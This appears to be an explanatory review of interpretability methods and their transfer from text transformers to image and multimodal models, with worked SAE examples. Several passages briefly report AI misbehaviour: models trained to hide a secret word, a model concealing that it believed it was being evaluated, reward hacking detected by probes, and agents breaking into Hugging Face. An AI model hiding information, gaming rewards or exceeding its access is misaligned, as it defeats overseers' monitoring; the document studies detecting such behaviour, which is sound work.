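# Applying interpretability methods from text transformers to image, video and multimodal models

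## The methods, the models, and four tests of transfer

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network arrives at its output. Researchers examine the numbers the network computes along the way, as well as its inputs and outputs. They developed most of their current tools on large language models, which read and write text. Many models now also take in photographs, video or screenshots, and some generate images or move robot arms, so researchers have begun to apply the tools to these models too.

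Researchers disagree about how well these methods transfer. In *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025) held that methods built for language models extend to multimodal ones "with moderate adjustments", particularly where researchers treat visual and textual inputs alike. Fifteen months later, in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote that advances with sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal state into parts that people may be able to name, "have yet to effectively translate to the visual domain". They attributed this mainly to the difficulty of labelling the parts. For example, a part of an image model that becomes active on pictures of dogs may represent dogs in general, one breed, or something the dogs are doing.

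The two claims conflict less than they seem to. The survey also lists interpreting visual activations in human terms as a new problem that needs its own methods, and it calls extracting circuits from multimodal models an open problem. Its optimistic claim is that a method can run on an image model and yield some insight, whereas Kravets and colleagues ask whether anyone can interpret the result. Much of the argument over transfer arises because people use the word "transfer" for both questions.

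### From words and pictures to tokens

Nearly all the models covered here are transformers, which process a sequence of vectors called tokens. For text, a tokenizer splits the input into words and pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up a learned vector for each piece. Images have no such vocabulary, so the model cuts the image into square patches and uses a learned linear map to turn each patch's raw pixel values into one vector. A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 16 × 16 pixel patches gives 14 × 14 = 196 image tokens.

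From there on, the computation is the same as in a text transformer. Each layer moves information between tokens (attention), transforms each token separately (the feed-forward or MLP part), and adds its result to a running vector for that token, the residual stream. The vector at one layer for one token is an activation. Any method that needs only a set of activations will run on an image model, which is a large part of the reason for the survey's optimism.

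The models differ in what surrounds this core. A vision encoder turns an image into image tokens for use in other tasks. CLIP, the best-known, learned by matching images with their captions, while DINOv2 learned from images alone. A vision-language model (VLM) connects a vision encoder to a language model through a small module, in the simplest case a single linear map, so that the image tokens and the words of the prompt form one sequence. The language model then answers in text. An agent that reads screens is usually a VLM that takes a screenshot as input and outputs a click or a keystroke.

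A diffusion model is trained to predict the noise that has been added to clean images. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each of many denoising steps, guided by a prompt that a text encoder has processed. Older diffusion models use a convolutional network, and newer ones use a transformer. A video encoder works like an image encoder, except that each token covers a patch over a few consecutive frames. If each patch spans two frames, sixteen frames give 8 × 196 = 1,568 tokens. A vision-language-action (VLA) policy takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" and outputs robot movements. Some designs output the movements as tokens, while others use a separate module to produce them as continuous numbers.

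### The methods

The simplest tool is the linear probe. To detect dogs, for example, a researcher collects activations from photographs with and without dogs, then fits a weight vector w and an offset b so that w · x + b is positive when the activation vector x comes from a photograph with a dog. For a quantity such as distance, the same weighted sum estimates its value. Probes need labelled examples, which Lin and colleagues consider their main drawback. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

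In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained twenty copies of the language model Qwen3-8B to hold a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. Probes identified the word from the activations almost perfectly, even when the conversation was about something else. But Bersia and Gaintseva point out that examples from the same copy appeared in both the training and test data, so a probe might have been recognising the copy rather than the concept.

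A probe finds only what its user was already looking for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network that rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

z = TopK(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The encoder matrix E gives each dictionary entry a score. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the others, and any negative score, to zero. The columns of the decoder matrix D are the dictionary's directions, x̂ is the rebuilt activation, and the vectors b and c are learned offsets. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make the reconstruction loss, ‖x − x̂‖², small over many activations. An older design, which Kravets and colleagues describe, penalizes the total size of the scores (an L1 penalty) instead of keeping a fixed number of them. They say the dictionary usually has 10 to 100 times as many entries as the activation has numbers.

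In a small example, the activation is x = (3, 0.2, 2) and the dictionary has the four directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8, 0). The offsets are zero, and the encoder scores each entry by its dot product with x, which gives 3, 0.2, 2 and −1.64. With k = 2, the SAE keeps the 3 and the 2, rebuilds (3, 0, 2), and has a loss of 0.04. With k = 1, it rebuilds (3, 0, 0) and the loss rises to 4.04. If the inputs that score highest on the first entry all show fur, and those on the third all show grass, one would say this token represents fur and grass.

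A person or a language model does that last step separately from the training, by looking at the top-scoring inputs and proposing a name. The whole process can require a lot of computation. Kravets and colleagues put the computation used for Gemma Scope, an open collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 language models, at about a fifth of that used to train GPT-3. Relabelling the features for the smallest of those models would take about half a million requests to a language model.

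Steering tests whether a direction affects the model's output. While the model runs, the researcher replaces the activation x with x + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength, and observes how the output changes. A negative α suppresses the feature. The direction may be a probe's weights, a column of an SAE's decoder, or the difference between the average activations on two sets of inputs. In an image model, the researcher can steer only a few patches.

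Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the corresponding activation from another run. Suppose a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. The researcher stores the activations from the first prompt, runs the second with one activation replaced by its counterpart from the first, and measures how far the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Repeating this over layers and tokens shows where the model holds the information that decides the answer. Lin and colleagues describe a closely related method, causal tracing. They report that factual recall in language models depends heavily on the feed-forward parts of the middle layers. In diffusion models, by contrast, concepts such as an artistic style were spread over the layers of the denoising network, though researchers could localise them in the text encoder.

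A circuit is the subset of parts and connections that carries out one behaviour. Feed-forward (MLP) layers make circuits hard to follow because each mixes thousands of neurons. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) describes the usual solution, a transcoder, which learns to predict an MLP's output from its input using sparse features. A transcoder resembles an SAE, except that an SAE learns to reconstruct its own input. Attention moves information between tokens, so nuppal had to build separate transcoders for it in order to replace the whole of GPT-2, an early language model. Once transcoders replace these parts, a researcher can draw an attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output on one input.

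Two further methods put an activation into words. The logit lens treats an activation h from a middle layer as though it came from the last layer. It computes softmax(W N(h)), where N is the model's final normalisation and W is the matrix that gives each vocabulary entry its score, to produce a ranked list of words. The list is often poor for early layers because they do not share the final layer's coordinates. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this by computing softmax(W N(Jh)), where J is the average effect of a small change at that layer on the final-layer vectors. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the readout further by fitting a separate J to each cluster of activations and learning weights that mostly discard the noisy clusters.

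A lens still returns one vocabulary entry at a time. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a model that represents "black hole" as an intermediate step toward "event horizon", for which the J-lens returns "black". Its method proposes whole phrases and scores each against the activation. Across five language models, this method ranked the right concept in the top ten for 36.6% of prompts when built on the J-lens and 54.5% when built on a related lens. A method that used a prepared list of concepts did so for 21.7%.

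An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In Bersia and Gaintseva's set-up, the oracle is a further-trained copy of the model under study and receives the activations at placeholder positions in its prompt. A researcher can then ask it for the secret word. In one set of experiments, an oracle trained on the original model named the word in 94% of cases, but oracles trained on models hiding that word did so in only 35%. A probe could still find the word inside the oracle, which had learned not to output it.

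### What text makes easy

These methods rest on assumptions that language models satisfy well enough for researchers to forget about them. Five matter for what follows:

1. A token has a meaning that people can name.
2. Features are sparse linear directions in activation space.
3. The model's output is a readable vocabulary.
4. One forward pass does the work that needs explaining.
5. An edited activation stays close to the activations the model normally produces.

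Features are also harder to name in image models than in language models. When a feature in a language model becomes active on the word "Paris", the word itself suggests much of the label. With an image, the labeller has to guess whether the feature responds to a patch's object, texture, colour, position or surroundings. The 2024 post *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability* describes an attempt to have GPT-4o label neurons from heat maps. For a neuron that responded to branches in the background, GPT-4o named the faces and bodies of birds. Labelling is harder still because an image token may not describe its own patch, as Kravets and colleagues found with CLIP.

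Probes, SAEs and steering all rely on the linear assumption. The assumption is not guaranteed to hold for text either, but a wrong answer about text is easier to notice because the researcher can read the input and the output.

Many vision models, by contrast, lack a vocabulary. DINOv2 returns vectors, a diffusion model returns an estimate of noise, and a robot policy may return joint movements, so a logit lens has nothing to project onto. CLIP offers a partial substitute because its text and image encoders share a space, so a part of the image encoder can be described by the captions nearest to its output. According to the same 2024 post, this works only in layers that already line up with the output space, which may begin around layer 9 of 12. Describing DINOv2 this way requires first training a map into CLIP's space, and the descriptions then inherit CLIP's biases.

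These methods assume that the behavior being explained comes from a single forward pass. That assumption suits the question of why a model's next word is "Paris", but it fits poorly with an image generated over dozens of denoising steps or a robot that moves, looks and moves again. It fits just as poorly with a language agent that reasons for pages and calls tools, so a failure of this assumption is not specific to images.

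Edits are safest when a natural counterpart can supply the replacement. In text, a writer can change one word and keep the rest of the sentence and the number of tokens, but removing a dog from a photograph leaves a hole that must be filled, and the fill can itself affect the model. The strength of an edit also matters. The 2024 post mentions a CLIP neuron that represents different political subjects at different activation levels, Donald Trump at one and LGBTQ themes at another, so increasing such a neuron's activation does not simply strengthen one concept.

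A method is only as portable as the assumptions it leans on hardest:

| Method | What the researcher has to supply | Assumptions it leans on most |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Labelled examples | Linear directions |
| Sparse autoencoder | Many unlabelled activations, then names | Nameable tokens; sparse linear directions |
| Steering | A direction and a strength | Linear directions; edits close to normal |
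| Activation patching | A matched pair of inputs | One forward pass; edits close to normal |
| Transcoder | Inputs and outputs of a layer | Sparse linear directions; one forward pass |
| Logit lens | Only the model's own output matrix | Readable vocabulary |
| Activation oracle | Questions and answers to train on | Content that words can express |

### Image networks came first

Circuit research started with image models. In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues published *Zoom In*, a study of InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies photographs. They traced how detectors of simple shapes in early layers combine into detectors of objects in later layers. A year later Gabriel Goh and colleagues, in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, described neurons in CLIP that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and written words.

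One neuron in InceptionV1 also responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, a puzzle that led researchers towards SAEs. The favoured explanation was superposition, in which a network with more features than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated features. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* explains that a network can do this without much loss as long as each feature is rarely active. On that view, researchers should study features instead of single neurons, and they need a second network to extract them.

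Cammarata has since reversed position, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the evidence from InceptionV1 was misread and that the confusion in its late layers came from faults in the architecture and weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. In the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons had one main function when their positive and negative activity were considered separately. The essay also found that SAEs mostly rediscovered existing neurons, according to a summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026). Cammarata calls all this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as a single function.

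Some independent support comes from text models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what each neuron adds to the residual stream and found that it contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. If the same is true of image transformers, an SAE is less necessary as a first step than most work on vision has assumed.

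### The record on text

SAEs have a mixed record on text, so it is hardly fair to fault them on images for missing a standard they also miss on text. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, an update listed in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the team found that linear probes did better than SAEs on practical tasks.

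This is to be expected, because a probe trains on labels for exactly the property at issue, while an SAE trains to reconstruct activations. The SAE's dictionary may therefore lack an entry for the property or split it across several, and any information the reconstruction drops is lost. SAEs can still be useful for discovery, though that is not a reason to use them as detectors. A dictionary can reveal properties that nobody has labelled, whereas these comparisons test only properties somebody had already thought of.

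By December 2025 the DeepMind team had stopped treating ambitious reverse-engineering as its main aim. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and Smith describe a turn towards concrete safety problems, with progress measured by experiment. Their motivating example is work at Anthropic that used steering to reduce Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, drew the same lesson from that case in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, saying that simple activation steering had proved more effective than more complex methods.

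Anthropic's interpretability team followed a year later. The team had long aimed to decompose networks into parts and explain behaviour from how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that it now favours research likely to help safety work at once or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning catches less. Another is a run of incidents in which investigators needed to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. He adds that tools that translate activations into text are already the basis of monitors in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

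*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. One copy of the model turns an activation into a description, and a second copy turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards both copies when the reconstructed activation closely matches the original. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

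Probes, the oldest of these methods, are now in daily use. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) places activation probes at the bottom layer of the company's internal monitoring, and Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect in real time when a model is gaming its reward. But their use is still limited. Henry's *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026) reports that the word "activation" does not appear in the evaluator METR's 91 pages on the OpenAI agents that broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

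### Four tests of transfer

Whether a method has transferred to a new kind of model depends on which of four tests it passes: reconstructing activations, yielding features people can name, predicting the effects of interventions, and outperforming simpler methods on a task.

Reconstruction is the easiest test to measure and to overrate. The usual measure is the share of an activation's variation that the rebuilt version misses. In the small example above, taking the average activation as zero, that share is 0.04 out of 13.04, or 0.3%, with two entries kept, and 31% with one. A stricter check is to feed the rebuilt activation back into the model and measure how much worse the model performs, since a small error can affect the part of the activation that the model relies on. This test does not apply to probes and steering vectors, because they do not rebuild activations.

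A feature's label passes this test if someone who has only the label can predict which new inputs will activate the feature and which similar ones will not. The label "dog" would fail for a feature that responds only to border collies. The test should include inputs that activate the feature moderately as well as those that activate it most strongly, because the top few can all share a property by coincidence. Testing a label on generated images can also mislead, because the generator may produce cartoon ships when the model learned from photographs.

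Before intervening, the researcher should predict what an edit will change and what it will leave alone. For example, suppressing a "dog" direction should remove the dog from a caption but keep the sofa. A random direction of the same length serves as a control, because a large enough change in any direction will alter the output. Testing a feature's effect in this way is separate from naming the feature. The 2024 post describes a feature in a small CLIP model that looked like a pie detector, and notes that without such an experiment, the feature might not affect whether the model answers "pie".

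SAEs on text have done worst in the comparison with simpler methods, though results can differ between tasks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that single neurons steer language models about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAEs should therefore be compared with a probe for detection, and with a difference of average activations or a plain instruction for steering. For image models, a researcher can also show the picture to a second model and ask what is in it, which requires no access to activations.

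## Training a sparse autoencoder on an image encoder

Training an SAE on an image encoder uses the same equations as training one on a language model. Most of the work is deciding where in the network to collect activations, how large and how sparse to make the dictionary, and how to find out what each feature represents.

### Choosing the encoder, layer and tokens

CLIP is a popular encoder to start with. Its text encoder supplies words for describing features, and VLMs such as LLaVA take their image tokens from it, so editing a CLIP feature can change what a VLM writes. An encoder's training also affects which features an SAE can find. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained SAEs on CLIP and DINOv2 and inspected the features by hand. One CLIP feature activated on car accidents, crashed planes and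 cartoons of crashes. Another activated on the Brandenburg Gate, the German national team's uniforms and Oktoberfest. Stevens and colleagues found no similar features in DINOv2, and suggest that captions taught CLIP to group pictures that look different. A manual search through 24,576 features can easily miss one, so the evidence that DINOv2 lacks these features is weaker than the evidence that CLIP has them.

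Late layers are the natural place to look for features that represent objects. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) compared four layers of a 12-layer CLIP model on a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge. The top features represented the bridge at layer 11 and its triangular shape at layers 5 and 8, and were hard to interpret at layer 2. Training the autoencoder on the second-to-last layer also leaves one more attention layer, through which edits to the patch activations can affect the rest of the network.

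Besides the patch tokens, CLIP has a summary token (usually written CLS) that gathers information from the whole image and is used to produce CLIP's output. Training on summary tokens alone requires much less storage. For the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet, the standard labelled collection, summary tokens fill under 4 gigabytes at 768 four-byte numbers each, whereas the tokens for all 196 patches per image fill about 720 gigabytes. With patch tokens, however, the researcher can highlight the patches where a feature is active and see a rough outline of whatever it responds to. Patch tokens are also necessary for work on LLaVA, because its language model receives them as input.

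However, patches activate more features than summary tokens do. With the same settings, Lim and colleagues counted about 25 active features on a summary token, and an average of 149 per token when they trained on all tokens. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, report 300–700 active features per patch, with more at the centre of the image, compared with 20–50 per token for SAEs on GPT-2. They take this as a sign of a fundamental difference between vision and language. Some of the gap may come from the settings. In their results for CLIP's first MLP, reducing the sparsity penalty to one-tenth raised the count from 57 to 598. A fair comparison would first match the two models' SAEs on reconstruction quality.

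### Choosing the dictionary size and sparsity

Stevens and colleagues used a dictionary 32 times as wide as the activation. Lim and colleagues and Joseph and colleagues each used one 64 times as wide, with 49,152 entries. Stevens and colleagues chose their sparsity penalty by looking at the features it produced. Pach and colleagues wanted a quantitative measure, so they proposed a monosemanticity score in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025). The score measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another.

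To compute it, they run a large set of images through the model and rescale each feature's activations to lie between 0 and 1. A separate encoder, DINOv2, gives the similarity s of every pair of images, as the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The score is the average similarity over all pairs of different images, with each pair weighted by the product of its two activations:

MS = Σ aₙ aₘ sₙₘ / Σ aₙ aₘ

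Suppose a feature has activations of 1 and 0.8 on two parrots, 0.2 on a telephone and 0 on everything else. If the parrots have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the telephone, the pairs have weights of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.16, and the score is 0.65. Had the feature responded equally to all three, the score would be 0.37. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight, but a sparse feature could not then reach the scores the paper reports.)

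To check the score against human judgement, Pach and colleagues put 1,000 questions to 71 crowd workers on Mechanical Turk. Each question showed the top 16 images for each of two neurons and asked which set looked more similar and focused on the same thing. Three people answered each question, and the majority agreed with the score in 79.0% of cases. When the two neurons' scores differed by less than 0.1, agreement was 55.7%, close to the 50% expected by chance. For differences of 0.8 to 0.9, it was 93.5% according to the main text and 100% according to the appendix. The score can therefore separate a clear feature from a muddled one, but it is a poor guide to which of two features with similar scores is clearer.

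Sparsity had a large effect on the score, at a price in reconstruction:

| Features kept per image | Variation reconstructed | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3% | 0.37 |
| 10 | 60.6% | 0.19 |
| 20 | 66.8% | 0.16 |
| 50 | 74.9% | 0.07 |

CLIP's own neurons averaged about 0.01, but that comparison favors the SAE. A raw neuron has some value on every image, so after rescaling nearly every pair of images counts, and the score ends up close to the average similarity of two random photographs. This would explain why the raw neurons' scores hardly vary (0.0135, with a standard deviation of 0.0003). An SAE feature is zero on most images, so only the few that activate it count. Some of the SAE's advantage therefore comes from sparsity alone, regardless of what the images show.

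The effect of width is less clear. The best feature's score rose to 1.00 in the widest dictionaries, but a maximum tends to rise with the number of entries, and a feature that responds to only two near-identical photographs would also score close to 1. On CLIP's final output, the mean score rose from 0.16 to 0.23 as the dictionary grew from one to four times the width of the activation, then fell to 0.13 at 64 times. These figures are for a Matryoshka SAE, which arranges its entries in nested groups and trains each group to reconstruct the activation without the later ones. Early entries therefore tend to be broad and later ones specific. The Matryoshka SAE scored higher than a plain SAE of the same size but usually reconstructed slightly less of the activation. *SAE++* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the nesting can also pass errors from broad features to specific ones.

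A reasonable starting point is a dictionary 4 to 16 times as wide as the activation, with about 20 active features for each summary token and more for each patch.

### Training and checking the reconstruction

Training takes little compute by the standards of language models. Pach and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps on one GPU, with 4,096 activations per step. Stevens and colleagues trained on 100 million patch activations, after subtracting the mean and scaling each activation to unit length. They also reset the decoder's directions to unit length after every step, because otherwise training could reduce an L1 penalty by shrinking the SAE's scores and lengthening its directions to compensate. Some entries "die", meaning no input activates them. Lim and colleagues and Joseph and colleagues both added a training term to revive them.

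Pach and colleagues' SAEs, with 20 active features, reconstructed 64% to 79% of the variation in CLIP's summary tokens. Lim and colleagues used a stricter check, putting the reconstructed activations back into CLIP. CLIP's accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs fell from 68.25% to 64.82%, so their SAE lost a little of the information that CLIP uses.

A related measure, the share of the loss that the SAE "recovers" compared with deleting the activation altogether, can be misleading. One of Joseph and colleagues' SAEs raised CLIP's loss from 3.41 to 4.52. It still scored 91% on this measure, but only because deleting the activation raised the loss to 16.3.

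### Naming the features

Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the images that activate it most. With a patch-level SAE, they must first combine each image's 196 patch activations into one number. Lim and colleagues count the patches above a threshold, which favours things that fill the frame. Taking the largest patch activation instead makes small objects more likely to appear among the top images.

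Class labels can help sort the features. Lim and colleagues add up a feature's activation over the images of each ImageNet class, convert the sums to proportions p, and compute the entropy, −Σ p log p. An entropy of zero means that all the images that activate the feature belong to one class. High entropy can indicate a feature for a colour or a style, or one with no clear meaning, which is common among features that are rarely and weakly active. It can also indicate a feature for dogs in general, because ImageNet gives each breed its own class.

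The images that activate a feature most strongly may not be enough to show what it represents. If the top sixteen all show border collies running on grass, they fit "dog", "border collie", "black and white fur", "running animal" and "animal on a lawn" equally well. Telling these apart requires photographs of a collie asleep indoors, a poodle running and a sheep on grass, which are harder to find than new sentences containing a given word. Highlighting the patches where the feature is active helps to separate the dog from the lawn, but the dog, its breed and its fur occupy the same patches.

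Stevens and colleagues give two cases in which a plausible name for a feature did not fit. They searched DINOv2 for a "Brazil" feature and found one that was active on their Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most were of lamps. CLIP's Brazil feature did better, staying inactive on Machu Picchu and the Argentinian flag. Another DINOv2 feature seemed to represent cars, but when they suppressed it, a van also disappeared from the model's labelling of the scene.

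In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) automate both naming features and checking the names. They cut each image into a grid and use a captioning model to describe every cell. A language model is then given the captions from five of a feature's top images, along with the feature's activation on each cell, and proposes a name. To check the name, a language model is given only that name and the captions for five other top images and five random ones, and predicts the feature's activation on each cell. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

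This procedure can show that a name predicts where a feature will be active on new images, which is most of what the naming test requires. It is weaker at deciding between a broad name and a narrow one. If the top images all show collies and the random ones contain no dogs, "dog" and "border collie" make the same predictions. Using near misses instead of random images would fix that. The language model works only from captions, so it cannot name a property that they leave out, such as a texture or a position in the frame. A high score also does not show that the feature affects the image model's output.

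Chiaburu and colleagues also tested whether less demanding measures could replace their score. Reconstruction quality, sparsity, several properties of the dictionary and Pach and colleagues' monosemanticity score correlated neither with one another nor with the new score. This is compatible with the Mechanical Turk study, in which people judged whether images looked alike, because images can look alike without anyone finding the words that predict which image comes next. Anyone relying on a feature's name therefore has to test that name directly.

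### Testing features by intervention

Stevens and colleagues edit a feature by encoding the activation, changing the feature's score and decoding. They then add back the SAE's reconstruction error, so that nothing else changes. The edited activation is x + (z′ − z)d, where x is the original activation, d is the feature's direction, and z and z′ are its old and new scores. This is ordinary steering, with the strength measured in units of the feature's score.

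One test used a linear classifier trained on CLIP's summary token to recognise 200 bird species. Suppressing a "blue feathers" feature in a picture of a blue jay changed the classifier's answer to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing "yellow feathers" changed its answer for a tropical kingbird to gray kingbird. In DINOv2, suppressing a "sand" feature in every patch of a beach scene changed the labels on the sand to "earth, ground" and "water", while the rest of the scene kept its labels. These examples are convincing because the new answers fit the removal of each property, but they were selected, and the study gives no success rate.

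Pach and colleagues ran the test in a VLM, LLaVA. They placed an SAE between CLIP and the language model and set one feature to a fixed value in every image token, leaving the language model unchanged. When they gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a short love poem, it wrote more about pencils as they increased the value of a "pencil" feature. Negative values had the opposite effect. Given a photograph of a cutting board with knives and strawberries, LLaVA first described the knives as wooden utensils and then left them out, but it still described the board and the strawberries.

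They also measured the effect over many features by asking LLaVA to describe the image in exactly one word. When they edited 1,000 features one at a time, using the blank image, the similarity between LLaVA's word and the feature's top images rose from 0.212 to 0.259. Random pairs of images and class names score 0.185, and correct pairs score 0.283, so the edits moved the similarity from about a quarter to three-quarters of the way between random and correct pairs. The rise was similar with 1,000 ImageNet photographs and ten features. They compared the edited runs with unedited runs, but not with edits along a random direction of the same size. The SAE was trained on patch tokens, whereas the monosemanticity scores are for SAEs trained on summary tokens, so those scores don't show that the features in this experiment are monosemantic.

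Many features have little effect of this kind. Joseph and colleagues increased the activation of each of 12,000 CLIP features in turn and measured how CLIP's probabilities shifted over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Only 1,322 features, or 11%, passed their threshold for a concentrated effect, and about 100 sent nearly all the probability to one word, such as "dragon". Some of the others may represent things the vocabulary has no word for. For example, one raised the probabilities of "sand", "desert", "beach" and "ground". In all, the features gave access to about 550 words, and a matching quarter of CLIP's neurons, 192 of them, gave access to about 50. The SAE's advantage here came from having more features, since on average each neuron gave access to more words than each feature did.

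Lim and colleagues tested features in groups. For each ImageNet class, they found the features most often active on its images. Removing these features lowered CLIP's accuracy on that class, while removing the same number of random features had little effect. They then used the dictionary to study how training a few extra input tokens adapts CLIP to a new task. On most of 11 datasets, the adapted model relied on the features already active for each class but connected them to the answers differently. The clearest exception was EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, where about four new features per class became prominent.

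### When two training runs disagree

All these results come from particular dictionaries, and retraining may produce a different one. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained the same SAE four times on the same activations, changing only the random seed. They paired the directions of two dictionaries to maximize the average cosine similarity, which would be 1 if the dictionaries were identical. For a TopK SAE on DINOv2, the average was about 0.5. They interpreted this as roughly half the concepts surviving and half being new, though the average would also be 0.5 if every direction had a mediocre match. Changing 5–10% of the training data had a similar effect.

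An ordinary SAE can place a direction anywhere that helps reconstruction, and many placements work about equally well. The archetypal SAE restricts the choice. Each direction must be a weighted average of real activations, with weights that are non-negative and sum to one:

D = WA

Here each row of A is an activation from the data, each row of W is a set of weights, and each row of D is a dictionary direction. The directions must lie inside the convex hull of the data, the smallest shape without dents that contains every activation. If the only activations were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the dictionary could contain (0.3, 0.7) but not (−0.6, 0.8). Fel and colleagues report that this constraint makes SAEs about as stable as older dictionary methods. A relaxed version, which lets directions lie slightly outside the hull, reconstructs as well as standard SAEs.

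The remedy is worth using, but a stable feature is not necessarily meaningful, since two runs can learn the same uninformative direction. With an ordinary SAE, a simple precaution is to train it at least twice and base conclusions only on features that recur. Otherwise, a researcher may conclude that the model has no feature for X when one run failed to find it.

### Comparing the SAE with simpler methods

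Joseph and colleagues came closest to testing SAEs against alternatives on practical tasks. In one task, they tried to make CLIP rely less on hair colour when classifying celebrity photographs as male or female, by setting to zero the features that were more active on blond people. At the best of twelve layers, this raised accuracy on the group CLIP classified least accurately from 77.78% to 81.11%. Removing neurons chosen in the same way reached at most 78.89%, and removing random features changed nothing. The accuracies are all multiples of 1/180, so the SAE's gain over unedited CLIP is probably six more photographs classified correctly. A looser rule for choosing features, which tolerated small losses in other groups, raised accuracy to 86.67%, compared with 80.56% for neurons.

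A second job was defence against typographic attacks, in which someone writes "tiger" on a picture of something else and CLIP classifies it as a tiger. Joseph and colleagues set 495 features that respond to writing to zero, at a cost of 0.7 percentage points of ordinary ImageNet accuracy. The rival was Defense-Prefix, which trains one extra token to go before the class name in CLIP's text input:

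| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska et al. |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| SAE features removed | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Defense-Prefix | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

Used alone, the SAE beat the rival defence on one of three test sets, by one point. It was mainly useful when added to the rival, because the two defences work on different halves of CLIP.

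Neither job included a linear probe for comparison, and Pach, Stevens and Lim and their colleagues did not run that comparison either. The linear classifiers in Stevens and colleagues' experiments are the models under study, not alternatives to the SAE. This gap is serious because probes have often outperformed SAEs on text, but it would be easy to fill. Joseph and colleagues already used labels for blond hair to choose their features. Researchers could train a probe on the same labels and remove its direction from the same layer. Until someone runs that test, a probe is the better starting point for anyone who has labels for the property of interest.

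The case for an SAE is stronger when there are no labels, because a probe can't be trained without them. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) describes a method that uses an SAE to adjust CLIP's summary token without labels. On a larger CLIP model, the method improved classification on all three datasets tested, though by less than on a smaller model.

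## Checking whether image features are sparse linear directions

An SAE returns a list of directions for any activations it trains on, even if the model represents nothing that way. Good reconstruction and sensible feature names therefore don't show that the dictionary matches the model. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that a dictionary of directions that matches the model exists. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines this hypothesis at length on DINOv2, the image encoder trained without captions, and proposes a different geometry.

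### The hypothesis and how to test it

Suppose an activation x has d numbers. According to the hypothesis, one dictionary D of c directions, each of length one, can express every activation as

x = Dz

where z holds the strength of each direction. Three conditions apply:

1. Overcompleteness: there are many more directions than dimensions (c ≫ d).
2. Near-orthogonality: no two directions overlap much, so |dᵢ · dⱼ| ≤ ε for every pair, with ε small.
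3. Sparsity: each activation uses at most k directions, with k ≪ c.

The conditions depend on one another. A space of d dimensions has room for only d exactly perpendicular directions, so if a model represents more than d features as directions, some of those directions must overlap. Slight overlaps do little harm if few features are active at once.

Finding that a dictionary of d or fewer directions reconstructs the activations as well as a larger one, with equally few directions active, would cast doubt on overcompleteness. A large dictionary is not evidence of overcompleteness, because the researcher chooses its size.

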